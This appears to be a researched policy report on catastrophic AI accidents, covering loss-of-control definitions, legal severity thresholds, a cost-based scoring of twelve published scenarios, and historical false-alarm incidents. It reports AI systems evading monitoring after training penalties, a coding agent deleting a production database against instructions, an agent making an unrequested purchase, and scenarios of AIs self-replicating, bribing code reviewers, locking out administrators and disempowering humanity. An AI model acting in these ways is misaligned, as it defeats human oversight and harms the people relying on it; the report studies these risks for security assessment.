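# Catastrophic AI accidents: scenarios, severity and national security assessment

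## What an AI accident is and why it is a security question

An AI accident is serious harm that an AI system causes without its developer, operator or user intending it. Such accidents range from a power cut to a permanent loss of human control over AI, though the largest are so far hypothetical. Researchers study them using ideas from safety engineering and computer science. Governments approach them with national security methods, as a United States task force is now doing, but those methods were developed to deal with people who intend harm.

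*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a fictional electricity company whose software decides minute by minute which power stations should run. The software is a machine learning model, a program that learns its rules from past data. It reads weather forecasts, economic figures and a public feed from the regional grid. One day an engineer at the grid operator, while debugging, accidentally puts simulated data showing a massive oversupply of power into that feed. The mistake lasts a few seconds, but in that time the software shuts down several major plants and the whole region loses electricity.

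Nobody in this scenario wants a blackout, and no machine breaks before it happens. The software works as designed, but on false data. It causes damage because it can close a station without human approval. If it could only recommend the closure, an operator would have a chance to question it.

An AI agent can do many kinds of things, whereas that software can do only one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". Such actions include creating files, doing things on the web and handing tasks to other agents. The same document distinguishes the AI model, which is the engine, from the AI system, which also includes the interface, filters and other parts. A model that performs well in its developer's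 tests can therefore still end up in a dangerous system.

How dangerous an AI system's error is depends on the system's affordances, permissions and deployment context, which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish. Affordances are the means of acting that the environment offers, permissions are the authorisations to use them, and the deployment context is the system's purpose and where it runs. For example, a connection to a company's server is an affordance, the right to delete files there is a permission, and whether those files are old newsletters or hospital records is part of the context. The same erroneous command can be a nuisance if it deletes newsletters and lead to deaths if it deletes hospital records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence, makes a similar distinction, noting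 that an agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019, most writing on AI risk divided it into misuse, in which people used AI unethically (most clearly with malice), and accidents, in which systems caused harm by behaving in unintended ways. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They added a third, structural risk, in which a technology changes the incentives and surroundings of the people who make decisions. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. On one reading, which historians dispute, this helped to bring about a war that few wanted, although the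 trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

Misuse, accidents and structural risks differ in whose behaviour would have to change to reduce the danger. For misuse it is the malicious person's, and for an accident it is the engineer's. Changing any one person's behaviour would do little to reduce a structural risk.

An accident can have more than one kind of cause, as the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car in 2018 shows. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the case a plain accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who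 was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The death was unintended, but the decision that allowed it was deliberate and resulted from market competition and the company's internal politics.

Whether anyone intended harm is a better test of an accident than whether anyone was to blame. Some people would reject the word "accident" here because it seems to excuse the engineers, a point raised in the discussion of a post on the forum LessWrong, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger of permanently ending or ruining humanity's future). The post can be read as arguing that much of the danger comes from negligence, which is neither accident nor misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS)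 also counts negligence among the sources of an "accidental hazard" in its dictionary of risk terms for American civil security. Blame and incentives belong in the account of causes, where an assessor can record several at once.

### Hazards, threats and adversaries

The DHS *Risk Lexicon* (2010) defines risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, determined by how likely the event is and what its consequences would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, but the result can mislead. An event with a one-in-ten chance each year of killing 100 people and an event with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing ten million both come to ten expected deaths a year, but few governments would prepare for them in the same way.

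Likelihood estimates can also be wrong if they assume that safeguards fail independently. In a DHS example, an attacker must get past guards, who fail one time in ten, and security equipment, which fails three times in ten. If these failures are independent, an attempted attack succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. But suppose the two barriers are replaced by AI monitors that have the same failure rates and run on the same underlying model. If every case that defeats the first monitor also defeats the second, both fail with probability 0.1, more than three times as high, and testing each monitor alone would not reveal the difference. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions such correlated failures as a danger where several agents share a base model, but adds that evidence from deployed systems is still limited.

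The distinction between a hazard and a threat causes most of the difficulty with AI accidents. A hazard is any source or cause of harm, natural or man-made. DHS's main definition of a threat is almost as broad and would include a storm. The accompanying notes use a narrower sense, in which a threat is directed at something and a hazard is not. A threat in this sense also has both the intent and the capability to do damage. Analysts estimate the threat of a deliberate attack by judging how likely an adversary is to attempt it, given its intent and capability. For every other hazard, they estimate how likely it is to occur.

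Nobody intended the blackout, so an analyst using the usual method would have lowered their estimate of the threat. Watching hostile groups would have revealed nothing, since the cause was a routine debugging session at a friendly organisation. Deterrence would not have helped either, because there was nobody to deter. The useful evidence would have been in test results, software logs and the program's list of permissions, most of which private companies would have held.

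Governments also plan for dangers that involve no enemy, such as floods and earthquakes. In 2011, DHS led a national risk assessment that covered natural and technological hazards as well as hostile acts. But estimates for natural hazards usually start from the record of past events, and there is hardly any record of severe AI accidents.

DHS also distinguishes adaptive risks, which come from people who change their behaviour in response to barriers, from non-adaptive risks, which come from natural and technological hazards whose characteristics stay the same whatever defenders do. AI agents do not fit neatly into either category. An agent is a technological hazard, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes cases in which developers penalised models for evading oversight and the resulting models produced outputs that evaded the monitoring instead. A safeguard that worked last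 year may therefore have changed the behaviour it was meant to catch, even if the model has no malicious intent.

Security agencies also cannot leave accidents to the engineers because an accident may at first look the same as an attack. If a saboteur had planted the false data in the grid's feed, the plants would have shut down in the same order, and for the first hours nobody might have known whether it was sabotage or an accident. A threat model describes the path from a cause, through a system and its surroundings, to a harm, and the cause need not be an adversary. Much of a threat model written for sabotage will therefore also apply to the accident, provided that it traces the whole path to the harm and does not describe only the attacker.

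### Two definitions of losing control

The most serious accidents in the literature fall under "loss of control", a term that an AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called "poorly defined to date". The two most widely supported definitions differ considerably.

One definition of loss of control comes from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which puts its AI Act into practice. It refers to risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The fuller wording in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adds possible origins, including deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. The other definition comes from the International AI Safety Report. Its 2025 edition required that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with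 "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The new wording includes cases where people could still recover, but only with great difficulty and at great expense. Stix and colleagues had questioned whether the old text covered such cases.

Stix and colleagues applied the definitions in the Code and the Report's 2025 edition to a real event, in which a coding agent wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions to make no changes. The event meets the Code's definition because the user clearly could not direct the agent reliably, but it doesn't meet the Report's because regaining control was simple. The 2026 edition's new wording excludes the event even more clearly, and the edition states directly that its scenarios differ from present cases of AI behaving in unintended ways.

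The choice of definition determines what kind of evidence an assessor can use. Under the European definition, loss of control has already happened, perhaps many times, so assessors can collect cases and look for trends. But that definition is so broad that it may include an agent that cheats on a test, and Stix and colleagues worry about officials raising false alarms. Under the Report's definition there are no cases to count, so assessors have to rely on experiments and argument. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Report's wording because it is narrow, which limits emergency planning to catastrophic and existential events. That is reasonable for emergency planners but would work badly for a warning system, because the first event to qualify would already be a disaster. The agent incidents of 2026 fall somewhere between a wiped database and an irrecoverable loss of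 control.

A third definition covers part of that gap. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, defines loss of control by whether the human operator can still prevent or limit unintended outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state. The test applies to one operator and one system, so a hospital could lose control in this sense without disruption elsewhere.

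None of the three fits the blackout well. The electricity company could have switched its software off at any moment, but it had no time to see that it should. An accident can therefore do great damage while control over the AI remains formally intact. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. The operators in the fictional region lost control of the grid in this way.

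### Misalignment and malfunction

A system is misaligned when it competently pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. It malfunctions when it fails at its task through error or breakdown. Usage varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes both reliability failures and loss of control as "malfunctions", while Stix and colleagues use "pure malfunctions" for those that don't involve misalignment.

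Arnold and Toner's fictional electricity company illustrates each. The blackout from false data was a malfunction. A year later, the company is using a new version that discards obviously wrong inputs when a record heat wave drives up prices. The software skilfully shifts production between plants and earns large profits. But its objective takes no account of wear on the equipment, and in the fifth week dozens of overstressed turbines fail, causing another blackout. The software worked well towards the objective it was given, but its designers had specified that objective badly, an error researchers call goal misspecification. Another route to misalignment is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns the wrong goal from sound training. The Report's example is an agent that learned to collect a coin which always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored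 it and went to the old spot.

Customers see a blackout in both cases, but the remedies differ. Better input checks would have prevented the first blackout but not the second. Misalignment can also get worse as systems become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that their training rewards by mistake. A perfectly aligned system can still malfunction, and Stix and colleagues expect this to happen occasionally even if researchers solve alignment.

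This affects how far security methods apply to AI accidents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose watching for signs such as scheming, deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources. These signs suit analysts trained to look for an opponent, but none would have appeared in the false-data blackout.

### What a review has to establish

For each scenario, a review therefore needs to assess how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how strong the evidence is for both. Severity is the easiest of these to discuss, but it is still hard to estimate. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control, but only 12 of these described the outcome concretely enough for them to estimate its economic cost.

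Likelihood is harder to estimate. DHS notes that past frequencies generally cannot yield a precise figure for new or very rare events, so analysts have to rely on personal degrees of belief, informed by whatever data exist. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that even a five per cent probability of the worst case should move decision-makers to act. This is a claim about what would justify action, though a hurried reader could mistake it for a forecast that the probability is five per cent.

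The quality of the evidence needs its own entry because equal probability estimates can rest on very different evidence. Two scenarios may both be estimated at five per cent, one from hundreds of recorded failures and the other from a chain of plausible arguments. A single new experiment could change the second estimate a lot but would hardly change the first.

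## How the severity of an accident is measured

Governments and researchers usually measure severity by counting deaths, injuries or dollars lost, and many call an event catastrophic once the count passes a threshold. These thresholds differ so much that an accident that is catastrophic under a state law can be millions of times smaller than one that meets a textbook's definition.

### Thresholds in law and research

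AI researchers have borrowed one benchmark from *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), which DHS led under a presidential directive on national preparedness. Officials listed 23 kinds of "national-level event" (events that could test the country's preparedness) and set a minimum size for about half of them. An earthquake qualifies if it causes more than $100 million in direct losses, and a dam failure qualifies if it kills one person. They set no minimum for others, such as a terrorist crashing an aircraft into a building, which let them include events that shock the country without killing many people. The list contains no AI accident, and the assessment mentions electric grid failure only as a candidate for later editions.

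Recent American texts on AI have settled on a different pair of thresholds. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), applies to frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier draft set the first threshold at 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

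New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amendment replacing its text in March 2026. The final definition, which the law firm Wiley quotes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, has the same two figures as California's and takes effect in January 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House, would write both figures into federal law.

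The casualty threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because an accident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would meet it. The other conditions are stricter. All the harm has to come from a single incident, and the model has to have done one of a few listed things. In the FRONTIER Act these are giving non-public help with a weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A hospital system that mistakenly gave 60 patients a fatal dose would probably have done none of these things, so a pure malfunction may fall outside the definition however many people it kills. The bill also excludes falls in share prices from its definition of property, so a trillion-dollar stock market loss caused by AI trading agents would not count.

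*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared the state bills with European rules. It found that every current American bill relies on high thresholds for casualties or economic damage, while the European Union also counts disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm.

Researchers tend to use much higher thresholds. A 2026 Delphi study, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds, used more than one million deaths or $100 billion. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm. The textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for events that affect about a tenth of humanity.

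| Source | What it applies to | Threshold | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security, 2011 | Earthquake, flood, hurricane, wildfire | More than $100 million | Direct economic loss |
| Department of Homeland Security, 2011 | Cyberattack on data | $1 billion or more | Economic loss |
| Department of Homeland Security, 2011 | Cyberattack on physical infrastructure | One death, or $100 million or more | Deaths or economic loss |
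| Department of Homeland Security, 2011 | Accidental food contamination | 100 people or more, and a response by several states | Hospital admissions |
| California Legislature, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Deaths and serious injuries, or damage |
| RAISE Act as amended, quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Deaths and serious injuries, or property damage |
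| U.S. House of Representatives, FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Deaths and serious injuries, or property damage |
| Delphi study, 2026 | Catastrophe | More than one million deaths, or $100 billion | Deaths or dollars |
| Chin | Catastrophic risk | For example several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order | Deaths, or a description |
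| Grey and Segerie | Catastrophic risk | About 10% of humanity, with recovery possible | People affected |
| Grey and Segerie | Existential risk | Humanity never recovers its full potential | None |

A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, or 16 million times the casualty threshold in the American laws. Readers who see a two per cent probability of an AI catastrophe therefore need to check which definition of catastrophe the estimate uses.

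Stix and colleagues searched the literature for a numerical definition of existential catastrophe and found none. It differs from the lower levels of severity because humanity cannot recover from it, even if people survive. Grey and Segerie include a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, although its death toll might be small.

### How Apollo Research priced twelve scenarios

In their *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues tried to put very different AI accidents on one scale. From the 130 works they reviewed, they kept as scenarios the passages that explain how an outcome comes about, either by narrating the events or by arguing for them in detail. The scenarios include a five-premise argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung that AI will probably lead to human extinction by 2100.

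The last filter was cost, which reduced 40 loss-of-control scenarios to 12. Stix and colleagues took the costs of six of these from published estimates for similar events and roughly calculated the other six themselves.

A price serves as a stand-in for two other quantities, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun, which means both preventing the AI from doing more and interrupting the process it has already set off, like stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall. Persistence does not include the difficulty of repairing the damage already done.

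The argument for using cost is that events which hurt more people cost more, and so do events which last longer. Stix and colleagues cite studies of blackouts, heatwaves and recessions in which longer events did cost more. They then turn the cost into a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The constant is $550 trillion, close to the paper's price for human extinction. A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. The denominator, the base-10 logarithm of the constant, is about 14.74, so every tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. An accident costing $1.4 billion scores 62 out of 100 (9.146 / 14.74), one costing $30 billion scores 71, and one costing $1 trillion scores 81.

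A score of 62 is the lowest that Stix and colleagues count as loss of control. They took the 2011 assessment's highest monetary threshold, $1 billion for a cyberattack on data, and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion. They call anything smaller a **Deviation**, an event that causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. For example, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without asking, although the user had told it only to find the cheapest option. **Bounded** loss of control is above the threshold, causes great damage, and is difficult but possible to contain. **Strict** loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be. They say that none of these boundaries is exact.

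Eight of the twelve scenarios are Bounded and four are Strict. Four end in extinction, two in engineered pandemics, two in disruption of critical infrastructure, and one each in war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and mass manipulation. Six come from two works, Critch and Russell (2023) and Kalra and Boudreaux (2025). The rest come from Shah and colleagues (2022), Barnett and Gillen (2024), Carlsmith (2024), Bengio and colleagues (2025), Dung (2025) and Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025). The scores below come from applying the formula to each estimate.

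| Scenario | Work | Estimated cost | Basis of the estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI copies itself illicitly, steals billions and bribes people to approve its code | Shah and colleagues | $3 billion | The scenario's own "billions of dollars" | 64 |
| An email assistant slowly makes a population anxious and distrustful | Critch and Russell | $6.32 billion a year | Medical costs if one more American adult in 100 had an anxiety disorder | 66 |
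| AIs that balance the power grid impose long blackouts | Kalra and Boudreaux | $2.26 trillion | 5–15% of American and EU demand unmet for three months | 84 |
| An AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and sets off skirmishes in Southeast Asia | Kalra and Boudreaux | $5.5 trillion | Two estimates for a conflict over Taiwan | 86 |
| A security AI locks administrators out of critical systems | Kalra and Boudreaux | $13.3 trillion | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole United States | 89 |
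| An AI helps terrorist groups to release biological weapons | Barnett and Gillen | $14.4 trillion | The cost of COVID-19 | 89 |
| People shut down a runaway automated economy, at the price of decades of hardship | Critch and Russell | $16.7 trillion | A 15% fall in world output, as in 1929–32 | 90 |
| An AI secretly prepares and releases a lethal virus | Bengio and colleagues | $120 trillion | 2 to 2.8 billion deaths at $50,000 each | 96 |
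| An AI kills almost everyone with dormant biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors | Kokotajlo and colleagues | $543.5 trillion | Average of two prices for extinction | 100 |
| AI permanently disempowers humanity, most likely through extinction | Dung | $543.5 trillion | The same | 100 |
| AI disempowers humanity, with extinction as one salient route | Carlsmith | $543.5 trillion | The same | 100 |
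| Humanity perishes before it can mount a coordinated defence | Critch and Russell | $543.5 trillion | The same | 100 |

### Problems with the price

The estimates are rough, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't all measure the same thing. The figure for the email assistant is a yearly cost, although the scenario runs for years. The figure for the automated economy comes from three years of the Great Depression, although the scenario describes decades of dislocation. For the security AI, the low and high estimates are $1.28 trillion and $25.4 trillion, so their average mostly reflects the high one.

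The *Playbook* also contains two small errors. A note gives $30 billion as the lowest cost on the plot, but the appendix lists scenarios at $3 billion and $6.32 billion. The appendix also gives the lower bound for the grid scenario as $0.82 billion, but its own multiplication (82.04 million megawatt-hours at $10,000 each) comes to $0.82 trillion. The average of $2.26 trillion uses the correct figure. The first error matters a little more, because Stix and colleagues correctly observe that every priced scenario lies above their lower boundary, but the $3 billion theft exceeds it by only a factor of about two.

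A more serious problem is that the plot uses the same dollar figure on both axes. Stix and colleagues had no separate estimates of persistence, because the literature rarely discusses it in detail. Because the two values are always equal, every scenario falls on the diagonal, and the plot cannot show whether severe accidents tend to be persistent. It also cannot represent an accident that kills thousands in a minute and then stops, or an AI that does little damage but that nobody can remove.

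In the scenario from Shah and colleagues, an AI has hacked into other systems to run illicit copies of itself, has bribed the people who approve its code, and empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to stop it. This scenario has the lowest severity score of the twelve, twenty points below the blackouts, because the only figure it includes is the amount of money stolen. The score doesn't reflect the loss of control, which most people would call grave.

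The dollar value assigned to a human life also distorts the scale. For the worst pandemic, Stix and colleagues follow the legal scholar Richard Posner in valuing a life at $50,000. An accident that did no other damage would therefore have to kill 28,000 people to reach the $1.4 billion boundary. One that killed 51 people would score 43, well within the class for inconveniences, although it would pass the casualty threshold in the California and New York laws. Those laws set a threshold of 50 casualties alongside one of $1 billion. If we treat the two as equivalent, each casualty counts as $20 million, or 400 times Posner's figure. In 2011, DHS avoided the problem by refusing to put a dollar value on deaths, and its threshold for some events was a single death. The *Playbook* kept only the monetary threshold.

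The price of extinction is the average of Posner's estimate, $600 trillion, and the total wealth of the world, $487 trillion. Posner's estimate also starts from $50,000 a life, and world wealth is used on the grounds that all of it would be lost. Because the price is finite, it has odd consequences. On the logarithmic scale, the death of everyone is less than five points worse than a pandemic that kills about a third of humanity and leaves the rest to rebuild, a smaller gap than between accidents of $1.4 billion and $10 billion. A planner who multiplied price by probability would also treat a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year as equal to a $5.4 billion accident once a decade.

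Extinction also passes the filter for concreteness too easily. Pricing a blackout requires knowing how many people lose power, where and for how long, but extinction can be priced without such details, and all four extinction scenarios share a single calculation. Stix and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this may distort the results, and suggest that later work might price the event immediately before extinction. Human disempowerment, in which people survive but lose the power to decide their own future, is very hard to price, and they leave it out of scope because it is so uncertain. Extinction's one-third share of the list therefore reflects the filter more than what researchers expect to happen.

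The same caution applies to their conclusion that "loss of control" should not cover events below $1.4 billion because no scenario in the literature with a cost estimate falls below that figure. People who write scenarios tend to choose large events, so the absence of small ones is weak evidence that the term should exclude them. The boundary also depends on which threshold one borrows. An AI that damages a power grid resembles a cyberattack on physical infrastructure more than one on data, and the 2011 assessment sets the threshold for physical infrastructure at only $100 million or one death. With the same adjustment for inflation, that threshold would move the boundary from 62 to 55. None of the twelve scenarios would change class, but a real accident costing $500 million would.

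Lawmakers have been less strict about excluding small events. The FRONTIER Act lists loss of control of a frontier model as a "critical safety incident" with no minimum number of casualties, separately from its definition of catastrophic risk. That seems sensible, since Stix and colleagues allow that some Deviations may be early signs of something worse.

### The case for separate axes

Financial losses and death tolls don't measure how quickly an accident develops. The fictional electricity company's first blackout developed in seconds and its second over five weeks. Even if both had cost the same, an engineer would have had time to prevent only the second.

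Monetary measures also leave out whether the damage can be reversed. A billion dollars of damage to buildings that a city can repair in two years counts the same as a billion dollars of damage spread over a century because nobody can remove an AI from an essential system. This omission matters more for larger events. If AI systems permanently took over every important decision, the economy might still grow without any unusual deaths, and the measured cost could be zero or even negative.

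A government can also stop functioning without much visible loss. If an AI locked officials out of the systems that pay benefits, run courts or pass orders to the armed forces, national output might barely fall in the first two weeks. Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of the security AI scenario, which disrupts government along with banking and hospitals, by analogy with hurricanes, but hurricanes mostly leave the national government able to respond. Chin's definition of catastrophe allows for such a case because it includes severe disruption of the social and political order.

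Some official methods already assess these things separately. The EU's Code of Practice, as Chin summarises it, covers how large a systemic risk's impact is, whether the risk moves at high velocity, whether it cascades and whether it is difficult or impossible to reverse. In its 2011 assessment, the Department of Homeland Security reported six kinds of harm separately: deaths, injuries and illnesses, direct economic costs, social displacement, psychological distress and environmental impact. Its analysts judged it infeasible to combine them into one number. They gave low and high bounds with each best estimate and compared events only to within an order of magnitude. The list omits loss of government function, which a review of AI accidents would have to add.

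The philosopher Nick Bostrom's grid, which Grey and Segerie reproduce, splits severity further into the scope of a harm (from one person to all future generations) and its intensity for each victim. Stix and colleagues suggest scoring each affected person's loss of health between 0 and 1, or measuring wellbeing. Either method would reflect the harm to the anxious population in the email scenario better than its medical bills do, though nobody has yet adapted these methods to AI.

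The main objection to separate axes is that they don't always produce a ranking. Officials have to divide a budget between AI accidents, pandemics and earthquakes, and a single number lets them compare all three. Many comparisons need no common unit, though, because a scenario that is worse than another on every axis ranks higher whatever weights are chosen. When each scenario is worse on a different axis, as with the AI that steals $3 billion and the one that blacks out the grid, someone has to decide how much an irremovable AI matters compared with three months of power cuts. Putting a price on both scenarios requires the same judgment, but the judgment is harder to see because it is part of an assumption such as $50,000 a life.

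Missing data is a harder objection. For most of the twelve scenarios, an assessor could say little about persistence or speed beyond "hours" or "years". DHS had the same difficulty with severe space weather in 2011, so it described such events in words and did not compare them with the others where the evidence was too thin. This approach leaves visible gaps in the results.

Even with good data, the severity of some accidents may be hard to measure because they have no clear starting point. The 2011 assessment included only events with a distinct beginning and end, but Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control may be a "creeping problem" in which nobody can say when control was lost. An assessor would have to choose a starting date before measuring such a case, and the choice would affect both how fast the harm appears to have happened and how much of it is counted.

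## Accidents with earlier automation and the AI scenarios modelled on them

Since hardly any severe AI accidents have happened, researchers often reason from accidents with older automation, such as missile warning computers, trading programs and power grids. Official inquiries have reconstructed some of these accidents minute by minute. Arnold and Toner say they based most of their scenarios on real incidents. For their scenario in which software blacks out a region, they cite the 2018 false missile alert in Hawaii as an inspiration.

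### Robustness, specification and assurance

Arnold and Toner sort AI failures into three types, using a scheme developed by a safety team at the AI company DeepMind. In one type, a failure of robustness, unusual inputs make a system malfunction. A frequent cause is distributional shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. In one scenario, millions of Americans check their skin for cancer with a phone app that was trained and tested mainly on people in northern Europe. The app misses many cancers on dark skin, and public health researchers notice the problem only a few years later, after hundreds of deaths.

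Failures of specification occur when a system is given a badly defined objective, as in the fictional electricity company's second blackout. Arnold and Toner also imagine a truck blocking a motorway near Los Angeles during a wildfire. Navigation apps send drivers down side streets that are empty because the residents have fled the fire. In another example, managers at a chip factory tell their software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. It destroys the machines that make the chips, because a packaging line that never starts cannot have an outage. This example is harder to believe, since the software has to find a mechanical flaw that nobody knew about.

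A failure of assurance means that people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. In one scenario, the software that directs New York's ambulances sends them all to a few hospitals in Queens on New Year's Day, and patients die in ambulances stuck in traffic. The dispatchers notice the pattern but do not intervene, because the software's earlier odd decisions had turned out well.

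One accident can involve more than one of these failures. Something unusual about the date presumably confused the ambulance software, which would be a robustness failure, but people died because nobody overruled it. Arnold and Toner expect severe accidents to be more likely under several conditions that all existed before modern AI: competitive pressure, complex systems, machines that act too fast for people to intervene, untrained or distracted users, and the same model running in many places.

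### False warnings of attack

In Arnold and Toner's most dangerous scenario, an American missile defence system can launch interceptors without human approval. Unusual weather over the Bering Strait produces a glare on the horizon, which the software classifies as a series of missile launches, and the system fires. Chinese commanders detect the interceptors on radar, believe they are under attack, and order a retaliatory strike.

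The first step of this scenario, a false warning of attack, happened on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch and then four more. It had misread sunlight reflected from clouds, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, broke procedure by not reporting an attack to his superiors. Physics Today reports that he did so because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing.

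The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are better documented. They came from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly. During a test on 9 November 1979, output from software simulating a Soviet attack appeared on the live warning displays. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a second-hand account by Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, in which the national security adviser was a minute away from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems had detected nothing. NORAD could never reproduce the exact failure.

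Arnold and Toner's first blackout happens in almost the same way, with simulated data entering a live feed. NORAD's officers could check the warning against satellites and radars before doing anything irreversible, but the electricity company's software shut down power stations within seconds.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two incoming missiles and soon afterwards 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The alert lasted about 33 minutes. NORAD changed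 its software to catch any repetition, but the change failed when the error came back three days later and set off another alert, which lasted 17 minutes.

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate investigation, explain why the officers concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different data. The Secretary of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter, adds that NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and never showed the false figures. This helped NORAD give a reliable assessment, but it also meant that NORAD could not see the data it was sending to others, which Hart and Goldwater list among the faults it later corrected.

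Official views of the danger differed. Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alerts had brought the United States close to starting a nuclear war. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, concluded that the recent false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". Both may be right, because an alert that would not lead the United States to attack could still alarm another country. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with their own, a U.S. defence official said only that he hoped they had equally good safeguards. The second half of the missile defence scenario depends on one country reacting to another's alert in this way.

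The Senate investigation also includes a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong, which accident reports usually lack. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four incidents reached the next level, which brings in senior commanders, and none reached the last, which brings in the president.

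The early stages of this procedure clearly removed many false alarms, but the count is much weaker evidence about the last stage. If the four incidents are treated as independent trials, zero escalations in four is statistically compatible with a true escalation rate of up to about 50 per cent. All four also happened outside an acute crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, thinks officers might have been jumpier if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

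During the Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003, killing both crew members, and another shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot, FlightGlobal reported. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at its radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and nobody caught either error in time.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found several causes for the Patriot friendly-fire incidents. The equipment for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot batteries had weak links to other air defence systems, so crews could not easily check what they saw. The system also worked largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust it. This would make sense under heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the Patriots engaged nine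 enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

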